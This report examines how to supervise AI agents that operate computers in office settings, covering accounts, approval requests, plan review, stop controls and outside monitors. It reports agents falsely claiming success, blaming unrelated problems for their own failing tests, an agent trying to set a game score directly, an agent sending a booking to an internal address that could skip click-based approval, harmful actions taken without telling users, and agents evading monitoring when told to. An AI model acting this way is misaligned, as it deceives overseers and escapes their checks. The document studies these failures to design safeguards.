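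A separate account can also give a bot too much access. One of the housing department's bots ran at an employee's request but logged in to a database under a machine's identity. The database couldn't easily show which employee was behind a search, and employees could have used the bot to see records they weren't otherwise allowed to see. The department's guidelines required such bots to use the employee's login. An agent that acts for someone should probably have no more access than that person, and the log should identify both of them.

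Login rules written for people don't always suit software. NHS staff use smart cards to reach national systems, and the approved virtual cards work through an identified person's phone. The directorate's guidance is that organisations should give robots physical cards, because with a virtual card someone would have to respond on the phone every time a robot started a session.

For payments, the clinic could ask its bank for a login that can prepare a payment but not release it. The agent fills in the form for invoice 2071, and the bookkeeper releases the £480 from a separate login. This works even if the agent doesn't recognise that the next click would spend money. The GSA's experience also suggests giving every agent account an expiry date, so that access ends unless someone renews it.

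### Asking before consequential actions

AI companies have mostly relied on confirmation requests. When OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025, the agent was meant to ask before significant steps such as placing an order or sending an email. It handed control to the user for passwords and payment details, and on sensitive websites it required the user to keep watching. Anthropic has advised developers to run its computer-use tool on a virtual machine with minimal privileges, and to have a person confirm financial transactions and other decisions with real consequences. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model in October 2025 with a separate safety check that reviewed each proposed action and could require the user's consent. These designs may have changed since the companies first described them.

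The amount of work that confirmation requests create for a supervisor depends on what triggers them. Suppose a task takes 318 tool calls, Claude Opus 4.7's average on OSWorld 2.0, and everything in it is easy to undo except paying a supplier and emailing a receipt.

| What needs consent | Requests per task | Time at ten seconds each | Requests for 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 318 | 53 minutes | 6,360 |
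| One step in 20 | about 16 | under 3 minutes | about 320 |
| Only the payment and the email | 2 | 20 seconds | 40 |

The median OSWorld 2.0 task takes a person about 1.6 hours, so approving every step would take more than half as long as doing the work, and the person would have to stay at the desk throughout. With only two approval requests, the bookkeeper could spend five minutes on each, comparing every digit with the invoice, and still finish in a fifth of the time that 318 quick approvals would take.

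Fatigue makes step-by-step consent less reliable. If one step in 318 is wrong, the right answer is "yes" 317 times, and few people would read the last request as carefully as the first. Suppose, using invented rates, that people asked twice catch eight wrong payments in ten, while people asked 318 times catch two in ten. Asking 318 times would then let through four times as many wrong payments. Measuring the real rates would take an experiment that plants errors in an agent's proposed steps and counts how often people refuse them.

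A compromise is to ask the person for approval once per turn, after the agent has looked at the screen and proposed its next few actions. Claude Opus 4.8 made about 482 calls in 103 turns, so this would cut the number of requests by almost four fifths. But each approval would cover four or five actions, and the later ones would run on screens that neither the person nor the model had seen.

#### What the person sees

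Limiting how often the agent asks for approval helps only if each request contains the right information. "Pay £480 to the supplier for invoice 2071?" looks fine even when the account number belongs to another company. A useful request would show the account number entered in the form next to the one on the invoice. The harness should take both numbers from the screen or the original file, not from the model's description of the payment.

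Someone has to decide which steps need a person's approval. An API makes this easy for payments, because a payment is a distinct kind of request and a program can hold every one for approval. When an agent works through the screen, the harness receives only the coordinates of a click, such as 640 pixels across and 400 down, and the button there could be Save or Pay. A model has to work out which it is and may guess wrong. The main advantage of setting a spending limit in the bank account is that it doesn't depend on the model's guess.

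Omissions never trigger a request at all. If the agent overlooks an invoice, nobody gets asked about it.

Approval also lengthens the gap between observation and action. In the earlier example, where the screen changes at random once every 300 seconds on average, ten seconds for approval raises the chance of a change before the click from 2.1% to 5.4%, and a careful one-minute check raises it to about 20%. The harness therefore needs to check the screen again after the person approves.

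### Reviewing and repairing a plan

A person can also approve the whole plan before the agent starts. *PLOVER*, a system built by Venkatesan and colleagues, turns an instruction into a list of steps that the user can edit and must approve. While the agent works, the user sees the current screenshot and which steps are complete. The user can correct the agent by typing a sentence, marking the right spot on the screenshot, or editing the remaining steps. After a typed or marked correction, the system shows the proposed new plan beside the old one and waits for approval.

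Corrections apply only to steps the agent hasn't taken yet. This preserves good work and the record of completed steps, but it doesn't undo mistakes. If step 4 paid the wrong supplier, the step stays listed as completed and somebody has to arrange the refund.

The system also has a stuck alarm, which halts a step when the agent keeps repeating the same actions and successive screenshots are nearly identical, then suggests a way to recover. It could have interrupted the agent that clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times. With the alarm, the user doesn't have to watch constantly for that kind of failure.

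The researchers tested how many failures a person could fix, using 38 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reportedly failed. Without help, the agent completed 12, partly completed 10 and failed 16. An expert then supervised a second attempt at the 26 it hadn't completed.

| Result of the 26 tasks | Without help | With an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Complete success | 0 | 17 |
| Partial success | 10 | 6 |
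| Failure | 16 | 3 |

The expert stepped in about twice per task. Each correction typically took less than 30 seconds and required no programming. In one case, the expert told the agent to use the supplier menu on the left instead of the archived list.

Some of the improvement might have come from trying again. All 38 tasks had failed in earlier tests, yet 12 succeeded in the first unassisted run. At the same success rate, a second unassisted run would have completed about 8 of the remaining 26. With expert help, 17 succeeded, which is far enough above 8 that the help probably mattered. The size of its effect is uncertain because the researchers compared the assisted runs only with the first attempt.

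How well an ordinary supervisor would do is less clear. The researchers present the result as an upper bound because the expert was the study's first author. The expert also knew that all 26 tasks had gone wrong once. A receptionist supervising an agent that usually succeeds has to notice the rare failure, and the 30 seconds don't include the time spent watching for it.

The team's earlier study with six users suggests that people have difficulty noticing when an agent is stuck. All six had experience with agents or automation tools, but most struggled to tell whether an early prototype was making progress, especially when it repeated actions and little changed on the screen. The finished system's stuck alarm and status displays address this complaint, but the repair experiment didn't test them on such users.

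Reviewing an agent's plan is better suited to finding a missing step, such as checking whether someone has already paid an invoice, than to finding a mistake in a particular payment. An agent can follow the plan "Open the invoice, enter the supplier's account number, submit the payment" and still pay the wrong account. Reviewing the payment itself can catch that mistake.

### Taking over and stopping

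In a takeover, the person uses the mouse and keyboard directly. This is often the quickest way past a password box or an unfamiliar pop-up, but the agent may not know what the person did. Plover lets users control the agent's machine by hand, but the researchers acknowledge that the plan doesn't yet record those actions. If the bookkeeper took over, paid invoice 2071 and handed control back, the payment could still be on the list of remaining steps. Before continuing, the agent should take a new screenshot and search the bank's records for the payment's reference, as it would after a frozen page.

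A stop control can only prevent actions the agent hasn't yet taken. If a supervisor takes 30 seconds to notice a mistake and react, an agent that spends 5 to 15 seconds on each reasoning step will have taken two to six more steps, each of which may include several actions. The control also has to cancel any actions already waiting in the harness.

At night there may be nobody to stop the agent, so it needs limits that work without a person, such as halting before the first payment to any new account or once the night's payments pass a set total. Somebody also needs the authority to restart the agent or to have staff do the work by hand while it is stopped.

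If the harness has frozen or doesn't respond to the command, the clinic can usually still stop the agent by disabling the accounts it uses at the bank and in the records program. This is much easier when the agent has its own accounts, because disabling the receptionist's would lock the receptionist out as well.

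## How far the record carries over to AI agents

Validators, sampled checks and limited accounts come largely from experience with scripts and robots. The argument for also requiring them for agents depends on four premises.

1. Agents act through the same screens as scripts, and nobody promises that those screens will stay the same.
2. Drift, bad timing and unchecked effects arise largely from the screen, not from the script.
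3. Where a script halts, an agent often improvises.
4. Halts were a main alarm, so when agents replace scripts, visible failures can fall faster than wrong results.

If all four hold, owners need checks that don't rely on an agent halting or on its own report.

The fourth premise can hold even if agents make fewer mistakes than scripts. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 phone numbers to change just after a redesign of its records program. A script halts on 60 of them and enters 10 wrongly. An agent halts on 2 and enters 8 wrongly. The agent is better on both counts, but 60 of the script's 70 failures raise an alarm, compared with 2 of the agent's 10. After 60 halts, a developer would also look at the new screen and might then find some of the wrong entries.

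### Ways around the screen

The first premise holds for agents that only read screenshots and click. Many others can use a structured description of the screen or work without the screen altogether. Of the 40 agent programs that Shao and colleagues examined, 58% relied only on screenshots, 15% only on structured descriptions, and 27% on both.

One such description is the page's source structure, which Selenium scripts also use. Another is the accessibility tree, a list of a window's controls that the operating system or browser maintains for screen readers, which read a display aloud to blind users. Each entry gives a control's type, name and state, such as "button, Save, enabled". An agent that picks Save from this list doesn't have to work out the button's coordinates, and a dark theme makes no difference.

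The quality of the accessibility tree depends on the program that supplies it. If a developer never named an icon, it may appear simply as "button". A remote desktop usually sends the agent's machine only a picture, so the tree contains a window and none of the controls inside it. Agents therefore can't rely on the tree for many of the old office systems that people want them to operate. A tree can also include a button that a pop-up covers, or omit something a person can see.

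Structured descriptions have problems too. Shao and colleagues found that agents relying only on them tended to fail in planning, because the agents mistook a fresh copy of the page's structure for evidence of progress. The descriptions can also be too long for the model. One browser agent could pass its model more than 530,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from a single page, when the model's limit was 128,000.

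A documented API avoids the screen and usually returns an explicit error when something goes wrong. But an API, like a form, can accept a valid phone number for the wrong patient. OSWorld-MCP (2025) tests agents that can choose between clicking and calling tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to other software.

Agents sometimes find an undocumented route. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) describes an OSWorld 2.0 task in which GPT-5.5 had to book a hotel suite. The model read the website's source code, found the internal address that receives reservations, and sent the reservation there directly. Vendors don't promise to keep such an address stable, any more than they do the screen. Some safeguards may also exist only in the form. A records program might reject a nine-digit phone number typed into the form but store the same number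 if it arrives by the internal route. If the clinic's approval rule is triggered by clicks on Pay, a payment sent this way bypasses it.

These routes should reduce misclicks and some failures from drift, which weakens the first premise. Checks are still needed because the routes do little to prevent an agent from choosing the wrong record, entering the wrong value or leaving something out.

### What the screen causes and what the script causes

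The problem of unchecked effects is almost the same for agents as for scripts. Any automation that sends a click but doesn't check the stored data can report a save that didn't happen.

Timing problems also carry over to agents. In 8 of the 40 programs that Shao and colleagues studied, the software reported success or captured the next view before the screen had settled. In a third of the programs, the agent could act before its target was ready, for instance by typing a command before opening the window meant to receive it. Both faults are familiar from flaky tests, and the agent's longer gap between looking and clicking makes timing problems worse.

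Drift does not fit the second premise well. A coordinate script breaks when the screen changes because it relies on a stored position. Agents have no such stored rule, which is probably why those in the experiments on altered screens usually lost some accuracy instead of failing outright. The record on locators is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent will fail after a redesign, except perhaps when the agent's developers have trained it on a single version of the program.

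The premise also leaves out much of what goes wrong with agents. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* reports an audit in which more of the real failures came from mistakes in planning and checking than from mistakes in carrying out an action, such as clicking the wrong control. Shao and colleagues can't say what share of agent failures comes from the screen, because they collected only failures in the software that connects the model to it.

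For that software, at least, their tool MalvaGuard offers a practical remedy. It searches an agent program's source code for missing checks before anyone uses the program. On 20 further programs, it reported 150 defects, of which 86 were real, and missed 26 other real ones. A developer could work with that rate of false alarms, but a clinic that rents its agent from a vendor usually won't have the source code to search.

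### Whether agents stop when they are stuck

The clearest evidence for the third premise comes from *CURA*. In about 9,100 model calls, its main agent, which ran on Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus, never used its command for declaring failure. The agent ended 64 of its 71 failed tasks by claiming success, and 61 of those claims mentioned no obstacle.

The agent's working notes often mentioned problems that were missing from its report. In one run it wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles," before declaring the task done. Remarks about changing approach or getting nowhere appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones, but the failed runs were also much longer, so there were more chances for such remarks to appear.

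The same system could refuse impossible tasks when its designers added a separate check. Before the agent changed anything, the same model examined the computer and decided whether the task was possible. With this check, the system refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks and no possible ones. Improvising therefore depends on when the harness prompts the model for a decision, and probably on what happens to a model in training when it gives up, rather than being a fixed trait of the model.

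Other agents do stop. In tests by Reintjes and colleagues, GPT-5.4 nearly always stopped without doing damage, but it also did almost no work, which makes it a weak counterexample. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports false-success rates from 13% to 89%, depending on the model. The rates were higher on easier tasks, because agents claimed completion after very little exploration. Simple jobs may therefore be the wrong place to relax supervision.

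Agents may also continue when the screen shows a good reason to stop. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents on tasks that can be recognized as harmful only from something on the screen. In one set of results, agents carried out the harmful action without telling the user in 76.7% of runs, and carried it out and told the user in only 1.3%. When the decisive fact was in an email the agent did not need to open, agents in one group opened it in 6% of runs and did harm in 92.7%. They stopped in eight of the nine runs in which they opened it.

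A script would have continued in all of these cases, since it reads only what its developer programmed it to read, so the agents did no worse than a script. But an office may give an agent work that a receptionist used to do, and a receptionist might have noticed that something was wrong.

### The missing comparison

To test the fourth premise properly, researchers would run a script and an agent on the same tasks before and after an interface change, and count how often each one halts and how often it produces a wrong result. No published study appears to have done this.

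The closest study is by Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*. They built a robot and an agent to download mammography and breast ultrasound reports from a Brazilian laboratory's web portal. Each system processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart. The researchers compared every download with a list of the reports each system should have collected.

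| Result over both rounds | Robot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Required reports missed | 0 of 142 | 5 of 142 |
| Other documents wrongly downloaded | 5 of 314 | 11 of 314 |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.03 | $0.19 |

The robot made 5 errors and the agent 16. Yet both scored 100% on logging in, finding registered patients and completing their downloads. A clinic that looked only at those rates would have seen two perfect systems. (The agent's 100% for complete downloads is hard to square with its five missed reports. Perhaps a patient counted as complete if either round collected everything, but Schulz and colleagues don't explain it.)

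The robot's errors were also easier for a developer to deal with than the agent's. Schulz and colleagues traced the robot's wrong downloads to a rule that sometimes picked the wrong part of a page, or a part that was still loading. They corrected the rule and saw no more errors from that cause. The agent missed all five reports in the first round and none in the second, and nobody knows why.

This is weak support for the fourth premise. The portal's layout didn't change during the study, so no drift halted the robot, and the study couldn't measure the effect of losing that alarm. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an old and cheap model, and a current one might well have beaten the robot. The agent also used the same fixed code as the robot to filter reports by date and keyword, which probably prevented some mistakes.

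A more basic objection is that scripts made silent errors too. A robot that leaves patients off a waiting list may do so without ever halting. If most of the old failures were silent, replacing scripts with agents loses little. Nobody knows what proportion were silent, because robot owners rarely counted wrong results.

The objection weakens the premise more than the conclusion. An agent that seldom halts needs a substitute for halts if they were a good alarm, and if they were a poor one, robots already needed independent checks.

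#### An alarm from outside

*CURA* describes one possible replacement for the lost halts. Its monitor checks for signs of trouble, such as long outputs, repeated screens, unusual step times and remarks about changing approach, without using progress reports from the agent. It raises an alarm when enough of these signs accumulate.

The alarm went off in 42.3% of failed runs, typically 31 steps before the end, and in 6.6% of successful ones. Having Claude Opus 5 make a new plan after an alarm raised the number of completed tasks from 290 to 305 out of 361. The monitor couldn't correct a false belief, and it was weak on quick, quiet failures. For example, it would have almost nothing to detect if an agent confidently paid the wrong supplier in 40 seconds.

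### Whether newer models make the checks unnecessary

Furze argued in September 2026 that computer use "has, for the most part, been solved". Furze bases this on Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and regular use of agents to maintain a website, update course materials and handle business administration. Unlike most benchmarks, this is real work, and its owner knows how the result should look and would probably notice a mistake. Furze adds that running agents directly on people's own machines has caused many problems.

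Steelman Labs had argued the opposite in July and called larger models and more tokens a dead end. It cited best scores of 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and 26.2% on Agents' Last Exam. The company has an interest in this argument because it is developing a separate, faster model to handle clicks and keystrokes.

The newest results are strong evidence against that forecast. The best strict score on OSWorld 2.0 roughly doubled within months, and Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* page lists 47.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra on a later version of Agents' Last Exam. General models have also become much better at finding what to click. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate controls in screenshots of professional software, OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

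Furze's claim fares better but still goes too far. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports a partial score of 89.3% on the offline tasks of OSWorld 2.1, a newer release, but no strict score. The partial score could mean that the agent did almost nine tasks in ten perfectly and failed the rest completely, or that it missed about three of 27 checkpoints on every task. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but the difference would matter to an office, because the first agent would complete most tasks and the second would fully complete none.

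#### Models that check their own work

The best objection to outside checks is that a capable model can check its own work. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) offers some support for this. It tested agents using four models on 13 computer-aided design tasks. Silent failures almost disappeared when the system required an agent to verify its design before claiming completion, and repeated attempts did not explain the improvement.

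That result supports self-checking only when something outside the model enforces it. Comparing a part with its specified dimensions is also easier than confirming that the open record belongs to the right patient.

Coding agents working on their own do worse. *FeatureArc* (2026) gave agents, including one running on Claude Opus 5.5, programming projects that grew in stages. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agents did not notice the earlier errors. When a stage ended with the agent's own tests failing, the agent usually blamed an unrelated or pre-existing problem (321 of 367 cases).

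Even a crude outside check can help. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents were told only that verification had failed, and they repaired a third to a half of their errors in one attempt. Office work through a screen may differ, because a clinic's agent can't repeat a payment the way a coding agent can safely rerun a program.

Better models and outside checks both seem to reduce unsafe behaviour, according to OpenAI's own figures. On its internal safety test for computer use, with tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 22.0% of the time and the newer GPT-6 Astra 2.4%. Adding an automatic reviewer of the agent's actions cut Sol's failure rate to 4.3% and Astra's to 1.8%. The test measures only unsafe behaviour, so it can't show how often either model enters a wrong phone number. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's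 in tests where the models were told to evade monitoring. If that trend continues, alarms that depend partly on an agent's written reasoning may become less useful.

#### When a check stops being worth its cost

At some error rate, checking costs more than it saves. Suppose a check costs £1 and catches 80% of errors, and a wrong payment costs the clinic £500 to sort out. The check pays for itself if the agent's error rate is above

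1 / (0.8 × 500) = 0.25%,

or one payment in 400. If a wrong phone number costs only £20 to sort out, the threshold is 6.25%, or one in 16. An agent with a 1% error rate would justify checking every payment but not every phone number.

Newer models may already be below the higher threshold on simple tasks, and some may be below the lower one. But before the clinic could safely stop checking, it would need about 1,200 correct payments in a row, each independently checked, to be reasonably confident that the error rate was under 0.25%. A new version of the model or the bank's website might then make that evidence out of date.

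### Failures that scripts didn't have

Some agent failures have little or no precedent in the record of UI automation. *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 14 users and on 221 Reddit posts, selected from 1,850, that described unwanted results from agents. The search terms included "mistake" and "fault", so the study shows what kinds of problems people had but not how often they had them. The agents were also much weaker than today's.

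#### Misread instructions

One user in that study asked an agent for a spreadsheet and got a questionnaire. Another mentioned the drinks chain Yidiandian, and the agent took the name literally, as "a little bit". An agent asked to book flights for the 19th and 26th chose the 18th and 27th. When a user hadn't supplied an address, an agent might type "example" into the address field.

RPA developers also misunderstand requests, but normally only once, while writing the script, and someone can test the result before the robot touches real records. An agent interprets the request again on every run. State validators help if somebody has separately written down the intended result. If the clinic generates the description of that result from the same ambiguous sentence, the validator may be wrong in the same way as the agent.

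#### Side effects nobody requested

An agent in the same study accidentally stopped a long screen recording, and the user lost all the footage. Another reportedly ordered two items without telling its user. A third was supposed to answer a question about the weather but began changing things on the computer.

Scripts can cause side effects when they click the wrong button, but an agent, unlike a script, can also add steps of its own, sometimes because they seem to help. In an example from Steelman Labs, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to play a game in an OSWorld 2.0 task and instead tried to set the game's recorded score to 150 directly.

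Other side effects look routine. In *Invisible Consent*, Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues (2026) studied how browsing agents handle cookie notices on mock websites. An agent may accept tracking for a user who doesn't know there was a choice. The clinic's validator would not detect this, because the consent goes to the website and never enters the patient database.

#### Screen text that acts as an instruction

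A script treats the words on a page as labels to match or values to copy. An agent's model reads all the text in the screenshot, and any of it may influence what the agent does next. Suppose an agent is asked only to change patient 4471's phone number, and the patient's page has a banner reading "Please update insurance details before continuing." The agent may ignore the banner, ask the receptionist, or start filling in insurance details with whatever it can find.

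An agent told to ignore all such text would miss good reasons to stop, such as a record showing that the patient has died or that the number belongs to someone else. The agents in *SEAM* did harm because they gave too little weight to facts on the screen. An owner can reasonably ask an agent to treat screen text as a possible reason to stop but never as a new task, though a model has to tell the two apart. Hostile text adds to the danger, and researchers at the University of Washington found that attackers can trick agents in ways that generally wouldn't work on people.

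#### Faults between the model and the screen

Shao and colleagues also found faults that arise because a language model's output has to pass through other software before it becomes a click. In 63% of the programs, that software could receive a command in a form it didn't recognise. One program crashed because the model had left out a comma between two coordinates, though a crash is at least easy to notice.

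Other faults are less obvious. One program replaced a requested scroll of 200 pixels with its own setting of 500, and another added irrelevant text to short search queries. A phone agent tried to tap item 70 on a screen where the software had detected only 66. In nearly half of the programs, the record of earlier steps and pages could grow too large for the model to process. Test engineers have not dealt with such faults for long, but ordinary software testing should catch many of them.

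### Old controls and their counterparts

The table rates the evidence for using each control with agents. "Strong" means several experiments agree. "Moderate" means one good experiment or several limited ones support the control. "Weak" means the case rests mostly on reasoning or on experience with robots.

| Old control | Counterpart for agents | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Several locators that must agree | Trial runs on altered versions of the screen | Moderate: they expose large differences between agents, but few include the newest models |
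| Conditional waits | Waiting for the page to settle, then checking the screen again just before the click | Moderate: effective in small experiments, with no results from working offices |
| Exceptions | A separate decision on whether the task is possible, plus an outside alarm | Moderate: the alarm in *CURA* caught 42% of failed runs by one agent |
| Run-time charts | Counts of steps and tokens | Moderate: a token count alone caught 34% in the same study |
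| "Completed" in the log | A comparison of stored data before and after the run | Strong on test machines, weak where several people edit the same records |
| Rerunning flaky tests | Repeated trials, with every result reported | Strong: several studies found tasks that succeed on some runs and fail on others |
| Retry rules | A search for the original transaction before any retry | Weak: sound reasoning, but no published trial with agents |
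| Sampled checks by staff | The same checks, with AI judges to select extra cases | Moderate: judges find many failures but miss some that look like successes |
| Named owners and log reviews | Named owners, separate accounts and approval of payments | Weak: audits show what happens without supervision, not how well it works with agents |
| Fixed steps | Narrow permissions and automatic review of each action | Moderate for review, from OpenAI's internal test; weak for permissions |
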